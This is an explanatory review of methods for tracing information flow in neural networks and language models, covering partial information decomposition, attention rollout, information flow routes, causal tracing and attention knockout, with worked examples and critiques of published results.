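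The theorem doesn't guarantee that the output depends on every path a researcher finds. It also assumes that the researcher can observe every connection, which is a serious difficulty in a brain but not in an artificial network. The amount of information flowing into a node needn't equal the amount flowing out, because a node can discard information or send out several copies of it.

Specifying which message to track avoids an error that can arise with Granger causality. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line, Bob returns an estimate over a noiseless line, and Alice replies with the error in that estimate. Bob's signals predict Alice's replies perfectly, so the measured influence from Bob to Alice is infinite, while noise keeps the influence from Alice to Bob finite, even though the message travels from Alice to Bob. Venkatesh and colleagues instead track information about the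 message, which grows in Bob's signals as his estimates improve.

Applying the definition can require a very large number of tests. If every node connects to every node, including itself, N nodes have N² connections, and a researcher may have to test each one against every set of the others. Each connection has about 17 million such sets in a network of five nodes, and about 34 billion in a network of six. Real systems can have far fewer connections. The brain's reward network has 11 regions but only 17 of 121 possible connections, which leaves 65,536 sets for each. Even then, tests with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 3,300 false alarms for a connection that carries no information, and stricter tests could miss real flow. An exhaustive search is infeasible for the 3,072 neurons in a feed-forward block of GPT-2 small.

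Like exact mutual information, the definition is too sensitive for ordinary networks, because it would count nearly every connection as carrying nearly every message. To be useful, it needs to measure how much information a connection carries, as well as whether it carries any, and to limit how finely the reader can distinguish signals.

### Redundancy and synergy

Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, use letters to illustrate the two ways signals can combine. If one letter contains an encrypted message and another explains how to decrypt it, the message is synergistic information, because it is available only from both together. If both letters contain the same plain text, the information is redundant, because either letter is enough.

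Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, tries to measure these parts separately. For two signals A and B,

information in A = redundant + unique to A

information in B = redundant + unique to B

information in both = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

In the split-bit example, the first two totals are 0 and the third is 1. If no part can be negative, the whole bit must be synergistic. But in general there are three equations and four unknowns, so we need another rule for calculating one of the parts.

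The best-known dispute is about a message made up of two independent coin tosses, A and B, with each toss also serving as a signal. Each signal has 1 bit about the message, and together they have 2. The equations hold whether each signal contributes 1 unique bit or there is 1 redundant bit and 1 synergistic bit. Williams and Beer's own measure gives the second answer, and critics objected that two independent coin tosses shouldn't count as sharing information. Since then, researchers have proposed at least 19 approaches, and Liardi and colleagues report no consensus.

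Part of the disagreement can't be resolved by a cleverer formula. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, prove that no decomposition can have all of these properties:

- no part is ever negative;
- renaming the values of a variable changes nothing;
- each part of the information about a two-part message is the sum of what it contributes about the first half and what it contributes about the second half once the first is known.

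Ordinary mutual information has all three. Adding signals also greatly widens the gap between the number of equations and the number of unknowns, and with five signals there are 31 equations for 7,579 unknown parts.

This dispute affects how much flow to assign to each connection, but not whether a connection carries a message under Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover's definition, which needs only conditional mutual information. Conditional mutual information includes all the synergy between a signal and the signals already known, so each connection in the split-bit example gets 1 bit, although the whole message is only 1 bit. Dividing that bit between the connections requires a further rule.

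A different problem arises when two connections carry identical copies, because observation can't show which one the next node uses. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) proposes a causal alternative in which the flow from some inputs, given all the others, is at least the conditional mutual information. A copy can therefore have a causal effect even though it adds no information once the other copy is known.

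Researchers have nevertheless applied these ideas to language models. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) ranks attention heads by synergy and redundancy, and reports that adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads harmed mathematical performance more than adding it to random or redundant heads. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), this synergistic core is absent from networks with random weights, so training must create it. The ranking considers heads only in pairs, because a full decomposition is intractable, so it would miss a message hidden across three signals by two coin tosses, where no two signals carry any information about the message.

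### Early measures between neurons

In *On Network Science and Mutual Information for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Davis, Bhatt and colleagues (2019) estimated the mutual information between pairs of neurons in consecutive layers and drew the network with thicker lines for larger values. To score an input feature's importance to an output, they multiplied the values along each path between the two and added up the products. In a small network that classified iris flowers, only three of the five neurons in the last hidden layer were central to the prediction, and the other two had activations of zero.

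Measuring neurons in pairs brings back the original problem, because an input M has zero mutual information with a neuron that computes M XOR Z. The evidence for the importance scores is also weak. Davis and colleagues compared them with the raw mutual information between inputs and outputs using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Their method scored 1.0, the maximum possible, with a p-value of 0.011, which is evidence that the two distributions differ. They interpreted this as a good match, but on the usual interpretation, integrated gradients matched much better, with a score of 0.25.

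A team in SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, tried to use mutual information to tell whether two networks compute something in the same way. They trained networks on five-bit sequences. Some had to return the first bit, and others had to return a random but fixed bit for each sequence. For a layer x in one network and a layer y in another, the team calculated

information ratio = I(x;y) / H(x,y)

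where H(x,y) is the entropy of the two layers' activations taken together. A ratio of 1 means that each layer's activation determines the other's. The team averaged this ratio over all pairs of layers and expected the networks with random answers to resemble one another more, since they had to memorise every sequence.

The graphs were messy and hard to interpret. The team concluded that they had tested a stand-in for their theory with a stand-in for its prediction, and that choices such as how close two activations must be to count as equal were arbitrary. The averaged score didn't reach its maximum even when they compared a network with itself. The ratio would have been a poor test anyway, because it is exactly 1 whenever each of the two layers gives a different activation for each of the 32 sequences, even if the networks work in completely different ways.

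### Whether flow shows where to intervene

A connection can carry plenty of information that has no effect on the output, for instance if it leads to a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. A signal can also carry no information about a variable M and still control whether a neuron passes M on. Suppose a ReLU neuron adds M, which is 0 or 1, to an independent signal W. If W is 0, the neuron outputs M, but if W is below −1, it outputs 0 whatever M is.

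Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, gave both counterexamples and tested how well flow predicts the effects of interventions in practice. They trained small networks on biased data and tracked two messages, the right label and a protected attribute such as sex. They defined a neuron's flow as the largest mutual information between the neuron and the message, conditioned on any set of other neurons in its layer. They then multiplied this by the size of a connection's weight to get the flow along that connection.

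To estimate information, they trained classifiers to predict each message from the activations. If a message is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and a classifier predicts it with 90% accuracy, the activations must carry at least 0.53 bits about it. The estimate of conditional information is the difference between two such minimums, so it is not itself a guaranteed minimum. The choice of classifier also limits what the method can find. On the census data described below, they used linear classifiers, which can't compute XOR.

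The researchers trained 100 networks from different random starts for each setup. They removed one connection at a time and measured the change in accuracy or in bias (how much the output revealed about the protected attribute). The table gives the correlations between flow and these changes, from the first layer measured to the last. A negative value means that removing connections with more flow caused larger drops.

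| Network | Label flow and accuracy | Attribute flow and bias |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | −0.35, −0.20 | −0.47, −0.03 |
| Census incomes, smaller network | −0.77, −0.11 | −0.52, −0.18 |
| Census incomes, larger network | −0.57, −0.51, −0.04 | −0.62, −0.48, −0.10 |
| Handwritten digits | −0.12, −0.19, −0.11, −0.02, 0.03 | −0.04, −0.09, −0.04, 0.03, 0.12 |

Even the strongest correlation, −0.77, accounts for only about 59% of the variation. Correlations were close to zero in most of the last layers, probably because two output neurons encoded the same yes-or-no answer and removing one connection affected only one of them. In the digit network, which had five hidden layers of six neurons, the relationship almost disappeared. The researchers suggest that removing any single connection from a network of that size has little effect.

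The weights may also partly explain these correlations. Removing a connection with a large weight would probably have a large effect whatever information it carries, and Venkatesh and colleagues didn't compare flow with weight size alone. Their experiments on whole neurons avoid this problem, because they chose neurons by the ratio of attribute flow to label flow, without using the weights. On the census data, gradually weakening these neurons gave a better balance between bias and accuracy than weakening random ones. On the artificial data, they could reduce bias by almost 10 percentage points while losing about 2 points of accuracy. These results are good evidence that flow can help to choose targets in very small networks, but they don't show that it would in a language model.

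They mainly hoped to help neuroscientists, who can observe many brain regions but intervene in few. In an artificial network, removing a connection to test it is often easier than measuring its flow, so measuring flow has to provide more than a list of connections to test.

*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (Gurushankar and Grover, 2021) uses intervention as the test of understanding. Under its definition, someone has reverse-engineered a system if they can write a short program that takes a desired behaviour and returns a smallest set of changes that would produce it. Each change alters what one node computes at one time step. The program must be short so that it can't simply store a simulation of the whole system, and the changes must be few so that they don't replace the system with a new one.

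Gurushankar and Grover use Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can solve this problem for every system. The theorem states that no general procedure can decide non-trivial questions about what programs compute. The proof doesn't rule out success with a particular network. If a network has limited precision and a maximum input length, an exhaustive search would eventually find the smallest change, though it could take impossibly long. The pruning experiments changed the networks' behaviour in the intended direction but didn't establish that a smaller change would have failed, so they meet only part of this standard.

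## Tracing a prediction back through the network

Researchers can't feasibly test every connection in a language model for information, so they usually trace its flow with numbers that a single run already provides. Attention weights are the easiest to obtain. In each head, a token's weights add up to one across the tokens it can attend to, so they seem to show where its information comes from.

The attention map becomes misleading in later layers. Suppose that "to" in the Mary prompt attends strongly to "went" in layer 9. Earlier heads may already have copied "John" to the position of "went", so "to" could be receiving the name and no information about the word "went" itself. Researchers have to trace the connections back to the input to find out which words a prediction draws on.

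### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to do this. Both start by averaging the attention weights over all heads in a layer. Since an attention block adds to a token's existing vector instead of replacing it, Abnar and Zuidema give that existing vector half of the total weight:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Here W is the matrix of a layer's attention weights, and I is the identity matrix, which connects each token only to itself. Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the last layer, L, down to the first:

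R = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁

Each entry of R is a sum over every path between one input word and one final vector, where each path contributes the product of its weights.

For example, a two-layer model might process "Mary left". In the first layer, "left" attends to "Mary" with a weight of 0.8 and to itself with a weight of 0.2, which become 0.4 and 0.6 after averaging with the identity matrix. In the second layer, the corresponding weights of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.3 and 0.7. "Mary" can attend only to itself, so its own weight is always 1. "Mary" contributes to the final vector at "left" by two routes: 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 directly in the second layer, and 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 through the first-layer vector at "left". Rollout therefore assigns 0.58 to "Mary" and 0.42 to "left".

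Attention flow treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the maximum flow from each word to the final vector. A path can carry no more than its narrowest pipe allows, and paths that share a pipe also share its capacity. In the example, the direct path from "Mary" carries 0.3 and the other carries 0.4, so the maximum flow from "Mary" is 0.7, compared with 0.6 from "left". The method calculates each word's maximum separately, so the values don't have to add up to one.

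Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small transformer that chooses between singular and plural verbs. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should be singular. They measured a word's importance by the effect of replacing it with an unknown-word token and, separately, by how sensitive the output was to small changes in the word's vector (the gradient). They also tested the methods on a version of the language model BERT that classifies sentences by sentiment. The table gives the rank correlations for the last layer.

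| Comparison | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb model, replacing words | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Verb model, gradients | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Sentiment model, gradients | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Both methods clearly improve on raw attention in the small model, but hardly at all in the more realistic one. Abnar and Zuidema also warn that in models such as GPT-2, where tokens attend only backwards, both methods favour the start of the text. The example shows why, since "Mary" can receive credit from "left" but can't pass any back. A third layer with the same weights as the second would therefore raise the rollout score for "Mary" from 0.58 to 0.71.

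Later work, such as *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025), develops the maximum-flow approach further. But rollout and flow both assume that an attention weight measures how much information passes along a connection, and researchers were already disputing that assumption when Abnar and Zuidema published their methods.

### Whether attention explains a prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explained a prediction, they would agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the weights would change the prediction. They tested this mainly on recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. The networks they used had a single attention layer near the output.

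Neither expectation held consistently. The rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure was about 0.37 for film reviews, but only about 0.1 for distinguishing posts about hockey from posts about baseball. In one negative review, the network attended mostly to "waste", but Jain and Wallace found alternative weights that moved the attention to "was" without changing the prediction.

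In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the weak correlations but objected to the experiments with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without changing the part of the network that computes them, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation even if it is not the only one.

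They then checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. Forcing a network to attend equally to every word barely changed its score on news topics (0.964 to 0.960), but lowered it more on identifying diabetes from hospital notes (0.775 to 0.706). Where equal weights work just as well, it is to be expected that altering the weights leaves the prediction unchanged.

For a stricter test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to make the same predictions with different attention. They then used the original weights, the alternative weights and equal weights to guide a simpler network that looks at each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal ones and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights were also much better on two other tasks, but no better on the fourth, distinguishing two types of anaemia. Learned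 weights therefore often contain information about which words matter.

The two sides partly disagree about what counts as an explanation. For tracing information, the more serious problem is that a recurrent network mixes information from neighbouring words before the attention layer. Its vector at "was" may already contain information about "waste", so moving attention between the two words may not change the information the network uses. Jain and Wallace's own results fit this account. In simpler networks without this earlier mixing, the correlation for film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Transformers have the same problem because they mix words at every layer, and rollout was an attempt to correct for it.

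### Weighing the vectors that move

A weight also says nothing about the size of what it multiplies. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output for one token as

output = Σ αⱼ f(xⱼ)

where αⱼ is the attention weight for token j and f(xⱼ) is that token's vector after the head has transformed it. They measure a token's contribution by the length of αⱼ f(xⱼ). A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, whereas a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 contributes 0.5.

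This correction changes the map considerably. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads give very large weights to the separator, a marker that ends each passage, but changing these weights hardly affected its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that heads tend to shrink the separator's vector most where they attend to it most (correlation −0.69), so little information moves. This supports an earlier suggestion that a head, whose weights must add up to one, attends to the separator when nothing else is relevant. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that rarer words have longer transformed vectors (correlation 0.75) but do not receive noticeably larger attention weights (0.06).

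Length is still an incomplete measure because it ignores direction, and two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel out. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, therefore measure how close each vector is to the sum of all of them. They include the token's existing vector in that sum, so they don't need to give it a fixed weight of one half, as rollout does. To trace a prediction back to the input, they multiply the layers' contribution matrices together, as rollout does with attention weights.

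One test of the method deleted the highest-scoring words and measured how much the predicted probability fell. Another kept only those words. The method beat gradient-based methods on both tests with three BERT-type models and four datasets, although the differences were small for short texts. The tests are imperfect because texts with missing words are unlike the ones these models learned from.

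*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) argues that attention weights and their transformed variants leave out other parts of the layer that affect how information mixes. A fuller trace must include the feed-forward blocks.

### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita include those blocks. Their method builds a graph for a single prediction in five steps:

1. Run the model once and store its vectors.
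2. Give each token two nodes per layer, one for its vector after the attention block and one for its vector after the feed-forward block. Connect the first to every token it can attend to, separately for each head, and the second to the output of the feed-forward block. Both also have an edge from the token's previous vector.
3. Start at the final vector of the last token and calculate how much each incoming edge contributes to it.
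4. Keep the edges whose share exceeds a threshold, such as 0.04, and discard the rest.
5. Move to the nodes where the remaining edges begin, and repeat until the search reaches the input.

If a node's vector is the sum y = z₁ + … + z_m, each edge supplies one of the terms, and its share is

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖y − z‖, 0)

share of zⱼ = proximity(zⱼ, y) / Σ proximity(z_k, y)

The size ‖y‖ is the sum of the absolute values of y's entries. The usual measure of length squares each entry, so the few unusually large entries that transformer vectors often have would dominate it. The proximity of z is how much the size of y would shrink if z were removed from the sum, leaving y − z.

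Suppose z₁ = (3, 0) and z₂ = (1, 1), so y = (4, 1), which has a size of 5. Without z₁, the sum is (1, 1), with a size of 2, so the proximity of z₁ is 5 − 2 = 3. Without z₂, the sum is (3, 0), with a size of 3, so the proximity of z₂ is 5 − 3 = 2. The shares are 3/5 = 0.6 for z₁ and 2/5 = 0.4 for z₂.

The formula can fail when vectors cancel. If the terms are (5, 0), (−5, 0) and (1, 1), the sum is (1, 1), with a size of 2.

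| Removed vector | Sum without it | Size of that sum | Share | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | (−4, 1) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| (−5, 0) | (6, 1) | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The vector (1, 1) gets all the credit, although removing either of the other two would change the sum far more. Kobayashi and colleagues' measure would instead give those two the most credit, even though they cancel each other out. No single list of shares can show both the large effect of each vector on its own and the zero effect of the pair.

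The search compares each share with the threshold separately and does not multiply shares along a path. An edge that supplies 5% of a node can therefore remain even if that node supplies only 5% of the final vector, in which case the edge contributes about 0.25% of the result. The threshold can also remove many small contributions that matter together. At the "to" that ends the Mary prompt, each layer has 12 heads that can each read from 14 tokens, giving 168 connections. If these supplied equal shares of the vector, each would supply less than 0.6%, and a threshold of 0.04 (4%) would remove them all.

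The search also doesn't take the answer into account. It explains how the final vector was formed, so it would give the same graph for "Mary" as for the model's second choice. Like an attribution graph, it treats attention weights as fixed, so it can't show why information moved.

### Comparison with two circuits

Ferrando and Voita's graphs for the Mary task contain most of the circuit's heads, plus several general-purpose ones. To separate the two groups, they counted how often each head kept at least one connection in the graph at a threshold of 0.03, then subtracted the same count for sentences with three different names. This removed the general-purpose heads.

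The previous token heads largely disappeared too, although they belong to the circuit. Ferrando and Voita conclude that these heads aren't specific to the task. But a head can be equally active in two sentences and still do something different in each. Later heads use what a previous token head records to recognise the repetition in the Mary prompt, but that record isn't useful in a sentence with three different names, where there is no repetition. Patching detects this difference because it changes what the head passes on, while counting active heads shows only that they moved information.

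The same distinction matters for the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), Hanna, Liu and Variengien describe a circuit in which attention heads carry the first year's last two digits to the end of the sentence, and feed-forward blocks 8 to 11 compute which numbers are greater. The circuit also accounts for much of the model's performance on some related tasks. It can also activate when it shouldn't, for instance when the sentence gives the year something ended and the model has to fill in the year it started.

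In Ferrando and Voita's graphs, the heads from this circuit were among the most important, along with many others. To isolate what was specific to the task, Hanna and colleagues had used a contrastive prompt in which the first year ended in 01. Ferrando and Voita traced the model on such prompts and found that all the important heads remained important. When they changed the ending to 00, the heads from the circuit became less important.

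They explain this by noting that a prompt ending in 01 still requires a comparison, because 00 would be a wrong answer. That explanation seems weak, because a prompt ending in 00 also requires a comparison, since 00 isn't greater than itself, and the two prompts differ by only one valid answer. Round years may differ in other ways, such as how the model splits them into tokens.

The result for 01 is also consistent with the circuit. If some heads carry the first year's digits, they should be as active when those digits are 01 as when they are 32. Patching replaces 32 with 01, and the output changes because the heads now carry a different number.

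### Is patching fragile?

Ferrando and Voita present the difference between 01 and 00 as evidence that patching is fragile, because a researcher's choice of prompt can change the result. They showed this only indirectly, by applying their own tracing method to both prompts instead of repeating the patching experiment. Their general criticism is still right, and Miller and colleagues' study of ablation methods gives more direct evidence that a researcher's choices can change a circuit's score.

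This doesn't necessarily count against patching, because "Why Mary and not John?" and "Why a name and not some other word?" are different questions, and each needs its own contrastive prompt. Attribution also requires choosing a measure of distance between vectors, which affects the shares, and a threshold, which affects the graph.

Speed is a clearer advantage. Ferrando and Voita's method took 5 seconds on 50 examples of the Mary task, while ACDC, the automatic patching method, took 8 minutes, or 96 times as long. They took ACDC's time from its original study instead of measuring it themselves, so the ratio may differ on the same hardware. Gradient-based approximations to patching are also much faster than ACDC, so the advantage over them is probably smaller.

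Their last argument is that attribution avoids the problem of self-repair, in which later components make up for one that a researcher has removed. Attribution removes nothing. If a backup head was idle during a normal run, it should get no credit in a description of that run.

For the same reason, attribution can't show what the output depends on. In the example with shares of 0.6 and 0.4, suppose that later components read only the second entry of the vector. Removing (3, 0), which has the larger share, would then not change the output, and the whole effect would come from (1, 1). The shares correctly describe what the vector consists of, but testing which parts the network uses requires an intervention. Attribution is therefore useful for finding candidates quickly, but patching is a better way to test them.

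### Tracing ordinary text

Attribution is most useful when nobody has designed a contrastive prompt. Ferrando and Voita traced 1,000 sentences of ordinary web text through Llama 2, an open model with seven billion weights. Almost all the heads that mainly read from the previous token were by far the most important in their layers. Other important heads joined the pieces of words split into several tokens.

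In most layers, the attention and feed-forward blocks added almost nothing to the vector for the first full stop in a text. Later tokens attended to that full stop much as they do to the marker at the start of the text. Both happened even when the full stop was part of an abbreviation, as in "St. Thomas".

Some heads were important only for particular kinds of input. The most important heads for addition were among the least important for ordinary text, and a few were active for addition but not for subtraction. To see what specialised heads pass on, Ferrando and Voita translated the heads' weight matrices into vocabulary words. One head that was active for computer code promoted words such as "iOS", "Xcode" and "iPhone". A flow graph doesn't show what heads pass on, so this analysis adds to it, but they didn't test whether removing any of these heads hurt performance.

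### Flow graphs for retrieval, reasoning and music

Three studies from 2026 used flow graphs to explain why models succeed or fail at more complicated tasks. Two of them also tried to improve the model by changing its flow, but only the study of music models removed the traced connections to test whether the prediction depended on them.

*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined systems that search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt. These systems often answer wrongly even when the documents contain the answer. The paper used attribution graphs built with transcoders, not information flow routes, to compare 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct on each of three question sets. Graphs for correct answers had longer paths and more connections, and were less concentrated on a few nodes.

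A classifier trained on these graphs was on average 11.53% more accurate at detecting wrong answers than the model was when prompted to judge its own answers. The model's self-assessment is a weak baseline because it used no labelled examples, while the classifier was trained on them. Correct and incorrect answers also came from different questions, so the graphs may partly reflect how difficult a question was.

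In prompts that mixed helpful and distracting documents, correct answers had more flow among the words of the question, especially in early layers. Guo and colleagues therefore multiplied attention within the question by 1.5 in those layers and halved attention to the documents. They also strengthened the flow from the question to the answer in later layers. Accuracy on 667 questions rose from 56.5% to 61.6%. This result is useful but does not test the graphs, because the researchers did not remove any traced connections or try a different reweighting for comparison. The graphs also hold attention weights fixed, so the intervention changed the part of the computation that they do not explain.

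Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, studied models that write out long chains of reasoning. They multiplied each attention weight by how sensitive the model's prediction error was to that weight, then averaged the results over whole reasoning steps. In wrong answers, early layers concentrated on the step the model was writing and made little use of the question. Later layers lost the connection to earlier steps more quickly than in correct answers.

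They tried to repair both problems while the model was running. In the first quarter of the layers, they set a minimum for attention to the question or earlier reasoning. In the last quarter, they added a small average of the previous step's vectors at the start of each new step. A 32-billion-weight DeepSeek model improved from 54.9% to 66.7% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, but only from 72.6% to 74.5% on the 2024 competition. The repair slowed the models by about a third or more. It raised the average over the two competitions from 63.8% to 70.6%, while using the same extra computation for longer reasoning raised it to 65.0%.

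An additional test makes it less likely that just any similar disturbance would have helped. When the researchers placed the boundaries between steps at random, the improvement for an open OpenAI model on graduate-level science questions shrank from 5.1 points to 1.6. They still call the link between the flow patterns and the improvement "suggestive rather than formally proved", which is fair, because the repair changed broad patterns of flow rather than the specific connections behind a particular mistake.

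Yu and Xia (2026), in *Harmonic Circuit*, tested their graphs more directly. They studied how two models that write music as text, ChatMusician and the much smaller MuPT, handled 963 extracts from folk tunes. In each extract, the harmony was about to return to the home chord, and the model had to predict the note that chord is built on. They used information flow routes to measure the connections between tokens, then repeatedly added the strongest connection leading into the graph until it included every token.

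The graphs contained 1.7% of the connections between tokens in ChatMusician and 5.3% in MuPT. Yu and Xia set the attention weights on all these connections to zero, a form of attention knockout. This made 83.2% of ChatMusician's previously correct predictions wrong, and 88.3% of MuPT's. Removing the same number of random connections left the predictions almost unchanged.

This is good evidence that the selected connections matter as a group. The evidence would be stronger if the random connections had contributed as much as the selected ones. The selected connections made up about 25% of the total contribution in ChatMusician and 30% in MuPT, including what tokens contribute to themselves, so removing them disturbed the models much more than removing typical connections would.

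Yu and Xia also compared different kinds of selected connections by removing the same number of each. In both models, removing connections within a single chord symbol did by far the most damage, although these made up only 10.7% of the graph in ChatMusician and 4.5% in MuPT. Most selected connections lay entirely outside the chord symbols, and removing these did about as little damage as removing random ones. In a smaller test on 98 four-part chorales, removing the selected connections from bass notes did less damage than removing random connections. A connection's large contribution to a vector was therefore a poor guide to how much the prediction depended on it.

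## Testing a flow by blocking or restoring it

To find out which connections a prediction depends on, researchers have to change them. They can damage the input and restore one activation to see whether that is enough to recover the answer, or run the model normally and block one path to see whether the answer depends on it.

The standard test case for both methods is recalling a fact. To complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", a language model has to get the city from its weights, because the prompt doesn't name it. The information also has to reach the last token, where the model makes its prediction.

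### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced this process with three runs of the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers store every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model usually gets the answer wrong.
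3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one stored activation, at one token and one layer. The rest of the computation then continues as usual.

If P is the probability of the right answer, the effect of the restored activation is

indirect effect = P(restored run) − P(corrupted run)

The experiment covered 1,000 facts known to GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring one vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. This strong effect in the middle layers, several words before the prediction, was a new finding. Strong effects at the end of the prompt were expected, because restoring the final vector there restores the answer completely.

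Meng and colleagues also tested which blocks were responsible. Restoring a single block's output did almost nothing, so they restored the outputs of ten consecutive layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring feed-forward blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention blocks recovered only 1.6. They then froze the feed-forward blocks at their corrupted outputs and restored single vectors again. Restoring a later vector still helped but restoring an early one no longer did, which implies that early vectors contribute mainly through the feed-forward blocks after them. Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the last token.

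Some cases differ from the averages. When the model gave the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric". When it gave the place where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive token was "Madame", so the model may have guessed from the French title instead of recalling anything about her.

### Attention knockout

Causal tracing identifies places where a restored vector helps, but not the route from there to the prediction. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, looked for the route by blocking attention. A head gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights:

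weight of token c = e^(score of c) / Σ e^(score)

Attention knockout sets a token's score to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. The other weights grow because they still have to add up to one. If three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the first raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4.

Information blocked at one layer could still pass at the next, so Geva and colleagues blocked it in every head over several consecutive layers, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, which has 28 layers and six billion weights. They tested each model on about 1,200 facts. Preventing the last token from attending to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, for example from 0.5 to 0.2. Preventing it from attending to the rest of the prompt, which expresses the relation ("is in downtown"), reduced that probability by 35–45% at earlier layers.

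From these and other experiments, they put together a three-step account:

1. Early feed-forward blocks enrich the vector at the subject's last token with many facts about the subject.
2. Information about the relation reaches the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention heads at the last token use the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject's vector.

For the enrichment step, they translated the subject's vector into its 50 highest-scoring vocabulary words and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", GPT-2 XL's words included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". The share of related words rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with about 4% for the average of the subject's starting vectors. Switching off ten early feed-forward blocks reduced the share by about 88%, while switching off attention blocks reduced it by less than 30%.

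For the extraction step, they translated what each attention block adds at the last token into a ranking of words. In 68.2% of GPT-2 XL's predictions, at least one of these additions had the model's final answer as its top word, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward blocks. When attention extracted the answer, that word ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads did more than copy the most prominent word. Some heads' weights linked particular subjects to answers, which suggests that models don't store facts only in feed-forward blocks. In about a third of cases, however, attention didn't visibly extract the answer.

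GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and GPT-J from 2021, and both are very small by current standards. The exact layers where each step occurs in these models are now mostly of historical interest. The order of the steps and the routes between tokens are more likely to carry over to newer models.

### Label words in a prompt

Blocking can also trace information from the prompt. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, gave GPT-2 XL and GPT-J a few labelled examples, such as a film review followed by "Positive" and another followed by "Negative", and then a new text to classify. They proposed that in early layers each label word gathers information about its example, and in later layers the last token reads this information from the label words.

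To test the gathering step, they stopped the label words from attending to the text before them. This changed the models' outputs considerably when done in the first five layers, but had little effect in the last five. Applying the same block to randomly chosen other words also had little effect.

The evidence for the reading step is less direct. In later layers, the last token's attention to each label word predicted the model's choice with a score of nearly 0.8, where guessing scores 0.5. This attention could accompany the choice without causing it. But Wang and colleagues also replaced the examples with stored vectors based on their label words. The model ran 1.8 times as fast and performed only slightly worse, so these vectors must contain most of the information it uses from the examples.

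### Later models and other architectures

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 models. In GPT and Llama models, restoring early feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token had the largest effects, as in the original study. In Qwen models, early attention blocks mattered more. The same was true of a DeepSeek model, but it is a Qwen model further trained on DeepSeek's outputs, so it hardly counts as a separate case. Meng and colleagues had already noticed that early attention mattered more in GPT-J than in GPT-2 XL, so the families may differ only in degree.

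Restoring and severing attention gave conflicting results in the Qwen models. Restoring early attention helped a great deal, but when Choe and colleagues restored the subject's vector, it helped almost as much with attention kept in its corrupted state. They concluded that severing had failed to suppress attention properly. The conflict could also arise if the same information arrives by two routes. Either route would then be enough, so restoring attention would help even though severing it does no harm. Choe and colleagues then set the attention outputs of five consecutive layers to zero and found that attention mattered more than feed-forward blocks after all. But this test used a different score, the share of the model's 50 most likely words that were related to the subject, so it doesn't settle which explanation is right.

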